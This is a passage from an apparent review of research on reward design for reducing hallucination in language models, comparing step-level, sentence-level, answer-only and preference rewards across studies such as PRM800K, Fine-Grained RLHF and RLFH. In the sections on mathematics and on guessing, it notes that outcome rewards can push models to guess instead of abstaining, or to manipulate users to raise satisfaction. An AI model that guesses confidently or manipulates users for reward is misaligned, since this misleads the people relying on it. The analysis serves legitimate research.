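The kind of supervision also made no clear difference on harder problems. On pre-algebra problems from another dataset, all the models got between 60% and 70% of final answers wrong.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

OpenAI's experiment used harder problems and far more labels. The paper behind the 2023 post, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), started from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF and had it write solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. People marked the steps as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. In nearly all of the data, they stopped labeling at the first wrong step. The dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

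The team chose most of these solutions because they were hard to judge. It repeatedly retrained its PRM and sent labelers the solutions that the PRM rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. As a result, only 14% of the labeled solutions ended in the right answer, although 73% of the labeled steps were correct. In a smaller test, selecting solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

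To compare whole solutions, the researchers needed to turn the step scores into one number. They multiplied them:

solution score = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n,

where p_i is the PRM's probability that step i is acceptable. In an invented example, a solution with five steps at 0.95 each scores 0.77, while one with four steps at 0.99 and a doubtful step at 0.30 scores 0.29. One bad step therefore sinks a solution. Longer solutions also lose a little, since each extra step multiplies the score by a number below 1. Using the lowest step score instead of the product made little difference.

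In the main test, the model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The solution the PRM ranked highest had the right answer for 78.2% of problems (391), compared with 72.4% (362) for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting.

Failures fell from 27.6% to 21.8%, but this is not evidence of a 21% reduction in hallucination. The test graded only final answers, so a solution with a false step and a right answer counted as a success. More importantly, the same model wrote the solutions throughout. Lightman and colleagues state that they did not try to improve this model with reinforcement learning, which they call "a natural next step". Single solutions from it would therefore have contained the same mistakes at the same rate, whichever reward model OpenAI had built.

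Even as a test of reward models, the main comparison is uneven. The outcome reward model learned from about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while the PRM learned from the specially chosen ones. The team therefore ran a controlled version with smaller models, in which the large PRM stood in for the human labelers. Three reward models learned from identical solutions but received different labels:

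- a label for each step, up to the first mistake
- one label for the whole solution, positive only if the large PRM accepted every step
- one label based on the final answer alone

Reward models trained on step labels did best at every training-set size, and those trained on the PRM's whole-solution labels beat those trained on answer checks. Reward models seem to improve when they aren't trained to reward correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, and to improve further when the labels show where the mistake was. This is the paper's best evidence for process supervision, though it concerns choosing solutions rather than writing them.

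The advantage also held on 234 questions from recent exams, including chemistry and physics, where the PRM's choices were right 72.9% of the time and the outcome reward model's 63.8%. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from DeepMind's findings to scale. In their data, a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better only as the number of step labels grew.

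### A detector for each type of error

*FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) made the link between mathematical errors and hallucination explicit. It sorted errors into six types. A step can conflict with the question, with earlier steps or with the user's instructions. It can also contain a calculation error, contradict a known fact (for instance, by giving a mile as 1.5 kilometers) or invent something, such as a nonexistent "Euler's Third Theorem".

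To avoid the cost of human labels, they had Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, insert errors of each type into correct solutions. They then trained six detectors, one per type, and combined their scores over all the steps. Like Lightman and colleagues, they used the combined scores to choose among existing solutions, here 64 per problem. They call this selection hallucination "mitigation". On MATH, the chosen solution had the right answer 58% of the time with the six detectors, compared with 53% for an ordinary PRM, 52% for an outcome reward model and 48% for majority voting.

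It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from labeling errors by type. A single model trained to recognize all six types reached only 54%, the same as a step model trained on the same errors without type labels. Li, Luo and Du attribute this to the rarity of each error type in the training data, which led the single model to predict "no error" too often. But using six models instead of one may also account for some of the improvement. The researchers also report fewer hallucinated steps in the chosen solutions, but they measured this with their own detectors, which had helped choose those solutions.

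The detection results are more informative about factual claims. Among inserted errors, the detectors found about 60% of the steps that contradicted earlier ones, matching ChatGPT and beating Claude 3 Haiku's 43%. They found only 64% of the fabrications, compared with 92% for ChatGPT and 99% for Haiku. Li, Luo and Du attribute this to the larger models' greater knowledge of the world. Inserted fabrications may be unusually easy to spot. On real solutions labeled by experts, the gap was slight but in the same direction.

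### From algebra to dates and citations

A reader can check "x + 3 = 7, so x = 4" from the text alone, but to check "the court decided the case in 1987" they must already know the case or look it up. Training a reward model on algebra teaches it neither the date nor how to find it. The people who labeled PRM800K needed mathematical skill and could see the correct final answer, while people labeling a biography would need a reliable source for nearly every sentence.

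The distinction has exceptions. A word problem may depend on an outside fact, such as the length of a mile, and a reader can check a sentence in a summary against the source document. The mathematics results are therefore probably better evidence about faithfulness hallucination than about factual hallucination.

Failing to work something out is also different from not knowing it. The model solved one very hard problem in Lightman and colleagues' paper only about once in a thousand attempts, yet the PRM still picked out a correct solution. This works because the steps in a correct solution follow from one another. If a model has never learned someone's date of birth, it can only guess, however many attempts it makes, and a correct guess looks just like a wrong one. The best response may then be to abstain, and training on labels for mathematical steps does not teach a model to do that.

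On the other hand, mathematics may understate what process rewards can do. Uesato and colleagues note that a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so training on final answers already discourages most wrong steps. They expect outcomes to be a less reliable training signal in other domains, such as those where a model can raise users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. A biography has no final answer to check, and an invented date in it often affects nothing that follows. Process rewards would therefore help more with biographies, provided that the judge can tell which dates are false. The mathematics experiments cannot show whether this benefit would outweigh the greater difficulty of judging facts.

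### Mathematical process supervision since 2023

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and their scores are a poor guide to current mathematical ability. The dataset and the basic method are still in use. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses PRM800K to compare a new reward model with an ordinary PRM, and finds the new one more stable and reliable. It also uses GSM8K and MATH500, the 500 problems Lightman and colleagues held out.

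Other researchers have changed what the labels record. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) separates error detection from step scoring, an approach similar to that of *FG-PRM*. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with solutions in which the model reviews its own work. Labels that stop at the first mistake suit these solutions poorly, because the model may go on to correct it.

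Researchers also label steps automatically. Monte Carlo labeling, which Yang and colleagues describe as widely used, rates a step by how often a model that continues from it reaches the right answer. These labels are much cheaper than human ones, but they don't show whether the step itself is correct, which is what PRM800K's human labelers judged.

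## Sentence-level rewards compared with whole-response preference training

None of the mathematics experiments used a preference reward, but a few other studies compare process rewards with RLHF. They test a model rewarded for individual sentences or claims against one trained on people's choices between whole responses. In the two clearest comparisons, one on text and one on image descriptions, the model with the finer-grained rewards hallucinated less.

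The cause is harder to establish, because the models differ both in whether the reward scores each sentence or the whole response and in whether labelers judged truth or preference. If the truth labels account for most of the improvement, developers could get most of it by asking labelers about truth and keeping one score per response.

### How Fine-Grained RLHF works

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) contains the most direct comparison. The model received an ambiguous factual question and relevant Wikipedia passages, then wrote an answer of several sentences. Labelers checked facts only against those passages, so the factual errors in this study are faithfulness hallucinations.

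1. **Starting model.** The researchers trained T5-large, a small Google model by today's standards, on 1,000 human-written answers.
2. **Error marking.** For about 2,850 further questions, workers read one response from this model and marked the passages of text that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and those that were incorrect or unverifiable. They also noted information that the response should have included.
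3. **Three reward models.** One predicts whether each sub-sentence (a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons) is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Another predicts whether each sentence contains a factual error. Both give +1 for no error and −1 for an error. The third gives the whole response a score for completeness.
4. **Policy update.** PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains the model on a weighted sum of the three rewards.

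The reward for token t is

r_t = Σ_k w_k R_k(segment ending at t) − β log(P(token) / P_start(token)),

where R_k is the score from reward model k and w_k its weight. If no segment ends at t, the first term is zero. The second term is the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model replies that it takes longer, then adds that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for its factual error, a total of −0.2. The second gets +0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for being factually correct, and the response gets another +0.3 at the end for completeness. A preference reward model would give the whole reply a single score, −0.35 in the illustration, even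 though the second sentence is correct.

These weights also let a false sentence earn a positive total reward if enough of it is relevant. A false sentence with two relevant sub-sentences would earn 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = +0.1. This doesn't necessarily make the sentence more likely, because PPO compares rewards with a predicted value.

Unlike GRPO, PPO can vary the credit within a response even when there is only one score. It trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward is still to come from the text so far. It then credits each token according to whether the outcome is better or worse than predicted. The value model could in principle learn from whole-response scores alone that a certain kind of sentence lowers the score, but it would have to infer this from many complete responses, whereas a sentence-level reward supplies the information directly.

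### Results against preference RLHF

For the comparison model, the same group of workers compared four responses to each question in pairs. Wu and colleagues told them to base their choices on all the errors they could find, so the preference labels already reflected accuracy, but combined it with relevance and completeness. Each labeling task took about six minutes and cost about $1.65 per question, so the finer labels were no more expensive. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes.

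Workers then marked errors in responses to 200 test questions. The model with fine-grained rewards made fewer factual errors than the preference-trained model, which in turn made far fewer than the starting model. The reward models' own scores on the full test set follow the same order:

| Model | Sub-sentences flagged as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Sentences flagged as factually wrong | Completeness score |
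|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.7% | 25.1% | −0.05 |
| Preference RLHF | 51.8% | 21.9% | 0.10 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 48.7% | 18.4% | 0.14 |

By this measure, fine-grained rewards reduced factual errors by 27% relative to the starting model, about twice the reduction from preference RLHF. The model trained with fine-grained rewards made 16% fewer factual errors than the one trained with preference RLHF.

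The 16% is only a rough estimate because the reward model that flagged the errors also supplied the training reward. It classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, and its mistakes were often on sentences that paraphrased the passages instead of copying them. A model that learned to copy more would therefore score better than it should, although copying does also keep it faithful to the passages. The human evaluation doesn't have this weakness, and it supports the direction of the result.

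Preference RLHF made irrelevance and repetition slightly worse, and one of the paper's examples suggests it did so by adding details the question hadn't asked for. Asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, the starting model wrongly gave Arthur Meighen an unbroken term from 1920 to 1926. Both trained models gave the correct dates for his two terms, but the preference-trained one also listed his years as party leader.

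Workers judged the fine-grained model's response more complete for 19.5% of questions and the preference-trained model's for 9.5%, with ties on the rest. On overall quality, they preferred the fine-grained model's response for 30.5% of questions (61) and the preference-trained model's for 24.5% (49), a gap that could easily be due to chance. The finer rewards thus had a clearer effect on particular errors than on which response people preferred overall.

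The preference baseline was also weak. Its reward model correctly predicted which of two responses people preferred only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wu and colleagues see this as a flaw of the method, since comparing long responses as a whole is more ambiguous and subjective than looking for one type of error. But a larger reward model trained on more data might have predicted preferences better and narrowed the gap.

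### Image descriptions

The other clear comparison comes from models that describe pictures. In *FGAIF*, Jing and Du (2024) started from LLaVA, an open model that takes images and text as input. They mainly compared their model with LLaVA-RLHF, which other researchers had trained with a whole-response reward based on human preferences.

Jing and Du replaced the human labelers with other models. ChatGPT split each sub-sentence of a description into small claims about which objects are present, what they look like and how they relate to each other. LLaVA 1.5, a stronger version of the model, checked each claim against the picture. Three reward models, one for each type of error, learned to predict these labels, and PPO penalized the sub-sentences the reward models flagged.

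The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters. MMHal-Bench and CHAIR both test for hallucination about images. The CHAIR column gives the share of descriptions that mention an object not in the image.

| Training | Hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench | CHAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 76% | 22.0% |
| Jing and Du's model without reinforcement learning | 67% | 7.0% |
| LLaVA-RLHF (human preferences, whole response) | 68% | 7.0% |
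| One reward model trained on AI labels | 60% | 7.0% |
| Three reward models scoring sub-sentences | 36% | 6.2% |

Compared with LLaVA-RLHF, the sub-sentence rewards lowered the hallucination rate by 47% on MMHal-Bench but by only 11% on CHAIR. The two models' answers were almost equally long on average, so shorter answers don't explain the difference. On the hardest part of POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF was right 80.7% of the time and Jing and Du's model 79.6%, although Jing and Du write that their model beats it on all metrics.

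The original LLaVA is a misleading baseline here. Without reinforcement learning, Jing and Du's model already scored 7.0% on CHAIR, so nearly all of the fall from 22.0% must have come from something else, perhaps earlier training on examples. If LLaVA-RLHF started from a similar model, the 7.0% score also suggests that whole-response human preferences did almost nothing to reduce hallucination in this case.

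The fourth row comes closest to separating the effect of the labels from that of sentence-level credit. Jing and Du replaced their three reward models with a single conventional one, still trained on AI labels. On MMHal-Bench, this version's hallucination rate was 7 points lower than that of the model without reinforcement learning, and the full method's was another 24 points lower. However, using a single reward model removed the distinction between types of error as well as sentence-level credit, and that distinction seems to matter. Removing only the reward for object errors raised the full method's hallucination rate from 36% to 56%.

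Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, kept human labelers but got finer information from them by asking them to correct the model's descriptions of images. A corrected description can differ from the original only where the original was wrong, so comparing the two shows where the error is, whereas two independently written descriptions differ in many ways unrelated to truth. Yu and colleagues report state-of-the-art trustworthiness, particularly for long responses, without a loss of helpfulness. They suggest the method could also reduce hallucination in text-only models, but leave that for later work.

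### Finer credit without truth labels

Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of more frequent rewards alone, using toxic language instead of factual errors. They trained two versions of GPT-2 on prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, and an existing toxicity detector scored the short continuations. One version received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence was added minus its toxicity afterward.

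The sentence rewards add up to the single reward minus a constant. If toxicity goes from 0 to 0.1 after the first sentence and to 0.6 after the second (invented figures), the sentence rewards are −0.1 and −0.5, which sum to −0.6, while the single reward is 0.4. The sentence rewards therefore carry no extra information about how toxic the finished text is, but they do show which sentence was responsible. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards. The comparison is slightly uneven because the penalty for drifting from the starting model was three times as strong in the single-reward version. Wu and colleagues chose the settings to give similarly fluent text.

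More fine-grained rewards thus helped the model learn what the detector rewarded, but whether that reduces hallucination depends on what the reward measures. In the question-answering experiment, Wu and colleagues also trained a version without the factual reward, keeping the sub-sentence reward for relevance and the reward for completeness. On the development questions, this raised the share of sentences flagged as factually wrong from 26.5% in the starting model to 36%, while training with all three rewards lowered it to 17.5%. The version without the factual reward tended to answer directly without drawing on the passages, which led to many hallucinations.

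*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general test, because its method needs only ordinary preference data. The method splits a response into short segments, starting a new one wherever the next word is hard for the language model to predict, since the words inside a phrase are usually easier to predict than its beginning. A reward model scores each segment and is trained so that the average score predicts which of two whole responses people preferred. No one labels the segments, so the reward model learns from many comparisons which phrases tend to appear in preferred responses.

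Segment rewards improved the general quality of responses from Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares responses with those of a reference model, the length-adjusted win rate was 18.9% before training, 27.1% with whole-response rewards and 31.1% with segment rewards. Pooling the segment scores into one reward per response lowered the win rate to 27.2%, so the gain came from delivering the scores separately. Rewarding full sentences gave 25.6%, lower than whole-response rewards, which suggests that the size of the unit matters too.

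Truthfulness didn't improve in the same way. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the model scored 54.4 before training, 55.1 with whole-response rewards and 54.7 with segment rewards. These differences are too small to mean much, and the benchmark doesn't test for invented details in long responses. But the segment rewards were strong enough to affect other abilities. They raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 86.7, compared with 77.8 for whole-response rewards.

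One of the paper's sample responses shows how a preferred answer can still be wrong. When asked to introduce Frederic Mishkin's *Financial Markets and Institutions*, the trained model fluently describes a different Mishkin textbook, *The Economics of Money, Banking, and Financial Markets*. A reader who didn't know the books might well prefer this to a shorter, more cautious answer.

### The same verdicts at three levels of detail

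The remaining combination keeps truth labels and varies how finely the reward assigns credit. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a method called RLFH. The model writes a response, splits it into sentences and extracts the separate factual statements from each, much as FActScore does. It then retrieves text from Wikipedia and judges its own statements as correct, wrong or too vague to verify, with separate labels for hedged statements.

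The model also rates how informative each statement is, from 1 to 5, because otherwise it could earn a good score by refusing to answer or by writing very little. The reward for truth is

truth reward = α × f(verdict) × |g(informativeness)|,

where f is positive for correct statements and negative for false or unverifiable ones. A false claim at the center of an answer therefore costs more than a false aside. PPO receives this reward at the token where the statement ends.

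Each sentence receives a second reward, which grows with the logarithm of the total informativeness of its statements. In an invented example, raising the total from 4 to 8 increases this reward from 1.6 to 2.2, while raising it from 8 to 12 adds only 0.4. Including more facts therefore increases the reward, but by less and less with each addition.

Wen and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 10,000 questions. Both models had already gone through their developers' alignment training. Llama's average FActScore across two question sets and one biography set rose from 63.9% to 68.6%, and Qwen's rose from 63.8% to 66.8%.

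These gains don't show that RLFH beats preference RLHF, which was not among the baselines. The closest baseline uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Here the pairs were meant to teach factual accuracy rather than general human preference. DPO brought the Llama model to 64.5%. Ordinary supervised training for accuracy brought it to 65.3%, but cut the number of correct facts per biography from 17.6 to 5.7.

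For the test of finer credit, Wen and colleagues used the same kind of verdicts but gave the reward once per response, once per sentence or once per statement:

| Reward given | Average FActScore, Qwen | Average FActScore, Llama | True facts per biography, Llama | False facts per biography, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RLFH training | 63.8% | 63.9% | 17.6 | 12.5 |
| Once per response | 65.1% | 64.7% | 15.9 | 9.3 |
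| After each sentence | 65.5% | 66.9% | 17.1 | 10.8 |
| After each statement | 66.8% | 68.6% | 17.3 | 11.0 |

Training on truth labels with one reward per response produced 43% of the full gain for Qwen and 17% for Llama, and rewarding individual sentences produced the rest. This is the best available evidence that both truth labels and sentence-level rewards matter, but the proportions are very uncertain because the two question sets had only 256 and 191 questions. If scores varied between responses with a standard deviation of 30 points (an assumed but plausible figure), an average over 256 responses would have a standard error of about 2 points, which is larger than some of the gaps in the table.

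The ranking also depends on the measure used. For Llama, a single reward per response produced the fewest false facts per response on all three tests, but also fewer true facts. This may be because a low score for the whole response also discourages its true sentences, so the model learns to write less. If so, scoring each sentence separately would let the model keep more of the true ones.

Qwen's results don't fit that explanation. As the reward became finer, Qwen wrote fewer biographies, and its biographies contained fewer true facts. It wrote a biography for 73% of the prompts before training and for 59% after training with a reward for each statement. Part of its improvement may therefore come from avoiding people it had little information about.

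The quality of the judge also affected the results. When a different model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, judged Qwen's statements, Qwen's average score was 64.3%, lower than when its own verdicts were combined into one reward per response. Llama scored higher with DeepSeek-V2-Lite's verdicts (66.3%) than with its own verdicts combined into one reward (64.7%). But training on DeepSeek-V2-Lite's verdicts also reduced Llama's biographies to 5.7 true facts each, about a third as many as before training.

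## Why rewarding only the final answer may increase hallucination

Answer-only rewards are the usual baseline in recent studies of process rewards. If training on answers alone makes a model hallucinate more than before, a process reward can look good just by avoiding that increase. Answer-only training seems to make models abstain less often, but its effect on the accuracy of what they write is less consistent. In one controlled experiment, it made one small model more faithful to its sources and another of similar size less faithful.

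### False steps that accompany right answers

Whether GRPO reinforces a false sentence, such as the one about the Atlas Mountains, depends on how often it appears alongside right answers. Suppose that a share p of all rollouts for a prompt are correct, and a share q of the rollouts that contain the false sentence. With an answer-only reward, the average advantage of the sentence is

(q − p) / √(p(1 − p)).

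If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the average is +0.2 and training makes the sentence more likely. If q is 0.4 instead, the average is −0.2 and training makes it less likely.

Nie and colleagues' results on small reasoning models suggest that q is usually below p. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered questions about news articles correctly, 21% of the sentences in its chain of thought lacked support in the article, compared with 41% when it answered wrongly. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 8% and 20%. An answer-only reward should therefore discourage unsupported sentences more often than it encourages them. However, these figures compare answers to different questions, and a hard question may produce both more false sentences and more wrong answers. GRPO only compares responses to the same question, so the link between unsupported sentences and wrong answers could be weaker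 there.

### Why guessing pays

OpenAI researchers give an example of a different kind of hallucination. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

Guesses like these begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text and receives no reward for its answers. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from the others. OpenAI proves, for a simplified setting, that a well-calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

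Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but a reward based only on the final answer does not encourage this. Suppose a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A guess with probability c of being right then has an expected reward of c, so abstaining is never better than guessing, however small c is.

OpenAI makes this argument mainly about benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so optimizing models for such tests will favor guessing. This argument is based on incentives rather than a training experiment, but the same incentive applies when the score is a training reward.

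Under GRPO, the pressure to guess is less uniform than the argument implies. Suppose four rollouts consist of one lucky guess, two wrong guesses and one "I don't know". The lucky guess gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, so training discourages the abstention as much as the wrong answers. But if every guess is wrong, all four rewards are 0 and the model doesn't change. The pressure therefore comes from questions that the model sometimes gets right, and it affects behavior on questions the model never gets right only if the habit of guessing carries over.

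Preference rewards can favor guessing too. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, and OpenAI's paper notes that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response containing hallucinations. A reward model trained on human preferences could have the same bias. However, the paper also cites evidence that RLHF has reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

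### Lost refusals

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) directly tested whether answer-only training makes models less likely to abstain. They used PPO to train four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They then gave the models unanswerable questions and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know.

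One test problem asks which number someone erased from a set of consecutive integers, given the average of the rest. The researchers had removed the information that the set starts at 1, so many answers are possible. The trained model assumed without basis that the set contained 18 numbers, and answered 37.

On 600 unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterward. After training, all four models refused less often on each of the three sets of unanswerable questions, and none refused more than 16% of any set. Only the exact words "I don't know" in the answer box counted as a refusal, so a model that pointed out the missing information in other words would have counted as hallucinating.

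The same experiment suggests that fixing this doesn't require a process reward. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those, still giving each response a single score. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Two of the other models improved by similar amounts, while the smallest barely changed. The models had stopped refusing because of which responses were rewarded, not because each response was scored as a whole.

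The repair also reduced accuracy on answerable problems, by as much as 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems and 5 points on school mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, but the study did not test how often it refused answerable ones. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the training problems generated in this way and judged about 87% to be correctly constructed. Some of the training problems were therefore probably faulty, and the training may sometimes have rewarded refusals of solvable problems.

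### Three theorems about answer-only rewards

Li and Ng argue that rewarding only the final answer causes hallucination more generally. They support this with three theorems about a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The theorems identify real difficulties in learning from such a reward, but none shows that this reward makes false statements more likely.

**Unstable updates.** Reinforcement learning estimates which way to change the model from a sample of responses, so the estimate varies from sample to sample. If the model answers correctly with probability p, Li and Ng find that the variance of this estimate is of the order of

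p(1 − p) × (gradient size)²,

where the gradient is the change that would make a correct answer more likely. They conclude that the variance is extremely high when p is small. But p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and is only about 0.01 when p is 0.01.

What does grow is the variance relative to the square of the average update, which is

p(1 − p) / p² = (1 − p) / p.

This ratio is 1 when p is 0.5 and 99 when p is 0.01. Li and Ng's proof also refers to this relative measure, and it describes a real problem. On hard questions, the model learns nothing from most samples, and a few cause large jumps. With eight rollouts per question and a 1% chance of success, 92% of groups contain no correct answer. This noise makes learning slow and erratic, but it doesn't push the model toward false statements in particular. GRPO also alters the size of these jumps by dividing by the standard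 deviation, which gives the advantages the same overall spread in every group that contains both right and wrong answers.

**Too much randomness.** A model must keep trying different responses to find correct answers that it rarely gives. Li and Ng express this as a minimum level of entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible responses. They argue that higher entropy raises the risk of hallucination.

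The positive minimum entropy follows from Li and Ng's assumption that the model gives every unexplored response at least a small probability, not from the reward. The reward is highest when the model always answers correctly, which it could do with no randomness. They also assume that more varied answers are more often false. But a model that answers "Egypt", "In Egypt" or "The country is Egypt" with equal probability has more entropy than one that always answers "Libya", even though only the second is wrong.

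If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, every rollout earns 0, so training has no signal to correct the error. This is also a problem in practice when the model isn't completely certain, because a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts will be missing from 99% of groups of eight rollouts.

This explains how a hallucination can survive training, but not how training could create one. A wrong answer receives no reward, so the theorem doesn't explain why its probability would have risen. Li and Ng call this state a "spurious local optimum", but its expected reward is 0, the lowest possible, so an algorithm that increases expected reward wouldn't move the model toward it. The model's confidence in the wrong answer would have to come from something else, such as pretraining or training on other questions.

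All three theorems are about final answers. They don't cover false sentences in the reasoning behind a correct answer, where process rewards have the clearest advantage.

### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

Li and Ng also compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, with ordinary models. In HaluEval-QA, a model must choose the correct one of two answers to a question. In TruthfulQA, it writes its own answers. The table gives the percentages of correct choices and truthful answers for four pairs of models.

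| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | HaluEval-QA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 53.0 → 45.2 |
| GPT-4o | o1 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 59.0 → 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.4 → 11.6 | 36.7 → 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.7 → 14.6 | 26.4 → 8.8 |

Li and Ng conclude that reasoning training dramatically increases hallucination. They base this on six pairs of models, and in every pair the model with reasoning training did worse. The six pairs did not include GPT-4o and o1, but the paper's results table shows that o1 did better than GPT-4o on both of these tests and on a third in Chinese.

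Four of the six pairs involve distilled models, which learned to imitate text written by DeepSeek-R1. These models had no reinforcement learning of their own at this stage, so their scores can't show the effect of an answer-only reward. DeepSeek-R1 did have reinforcement learning, but it also learned from written examples of reasoning, so comparing it with DeepSeek-V3 doesn't isolate the reward's effect either.

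Some of the scores are also hard to believe. Random guessing between two answers would be right about 50% of the time, and with 10,000 questions luck would move that by only about a percentage point. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%. To do that by judgment, it would have to identify the correct answer in most cases and then give the other one. Many of its outputs were probably unusable instead. The prompt told models to put their reasoning and final answer between particular markers, and a response that broke off or used another format may have counted as wrong. If the model guessed at random whenever it gave a usable answer, a score of 11.6% would mean about 77% of its outputs were unusable.

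Li and Ng don't report how many outputs they couldn't read, but other evidence also suggests that the 11.6% score doesn't measure knowledge. Nie and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same distilled series on HaluEval-QA, and it scored 45.9%. The two teams' procedures may differ, but a smaller model would be unlikely to score four times as high if the 11.6% measured knowledge. In their appendix, Li and Ng also mention incomplete outputs and mismatches with the reference answer among the causes of DeepSeek-R1's errors.

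That appendix describes a manual review of 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not. Most of R1's errors came from mistakes in its reasoning. But the review covers only questions on which R1 did worse, so it leaves out any on which R1's reasoning corrected one of V3's errors. It also can't show that the reward caused the mistakes.

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They measured accuracy on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a set of easier factual questions, without giving the models any source text. They compared 12 reasoning models with ordinary counterparts and grouped the reasoning models by training method.

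| Training of the reasoning model | Pairs | Change on SimpleQA (points) | Change on TriviaQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written examples, then answer-only reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Answer-only reinforcement learning alone | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Written examples alone | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 in Li and Ng's tests but better here, scoring 28.5% against 23.8% on SimpleQA. Models trained only on written examples mostly lost accuracy, even though they were never trained with an answer-only reward. If that reward were the main cause of hallucination in reasoning models, one would expect the opposite in both cases.

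Yao and colleagues found that models trained only on written examples, or only with reinforcement learning, were more likely to repeat the same flawed reasoning or to give an answer that didn't match their reasoning. They suggest that when developers skip the written examples, the instability of reinforcement learning explains much of the damage. In the worst case, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 45.4% to 15.5%. A drop this large may have occurred because the model often failed to produce a proper answer, rather than because it lost two-thirds of its knowledge.

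One of the four pairs in the top row is a single model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched on and off, so that comparison doesn't show the effect of training. More importantly, a model's accuracy and hallucination rate can rise together. For example, a hypothetical model that goes from 24% right, 40% wrong and 36% abstentions to 28% right and 72% wrong has become more accurate but hallucinates far more often. Yao and colleagues don't report abstentions, so we can't rule this out from their figures.

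*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, treats this disagreement as unresolved. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a later survey, explains that more comparisons of this kind won't settle it because they are "pipeline-confounded", meaning that the data, the rewards and the optimization all change together. It recommends starting every run from the same copy of a model, assigning different rewards at random, keeping everything else fixed and repeating the training with several random seeds.

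Developers have reported mixed results. According to Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek reported an improvement on SimpleQA for R1, while OpenAI found more hallucination in o3 than in its earlier reasoning model o1. Neither result isolates the effect of the reward used in training. Developers have since released several newer generations of models, so these 2025 figures are a poor guide to how often the newer models hallucinate.

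### The same models before and after answer-only training

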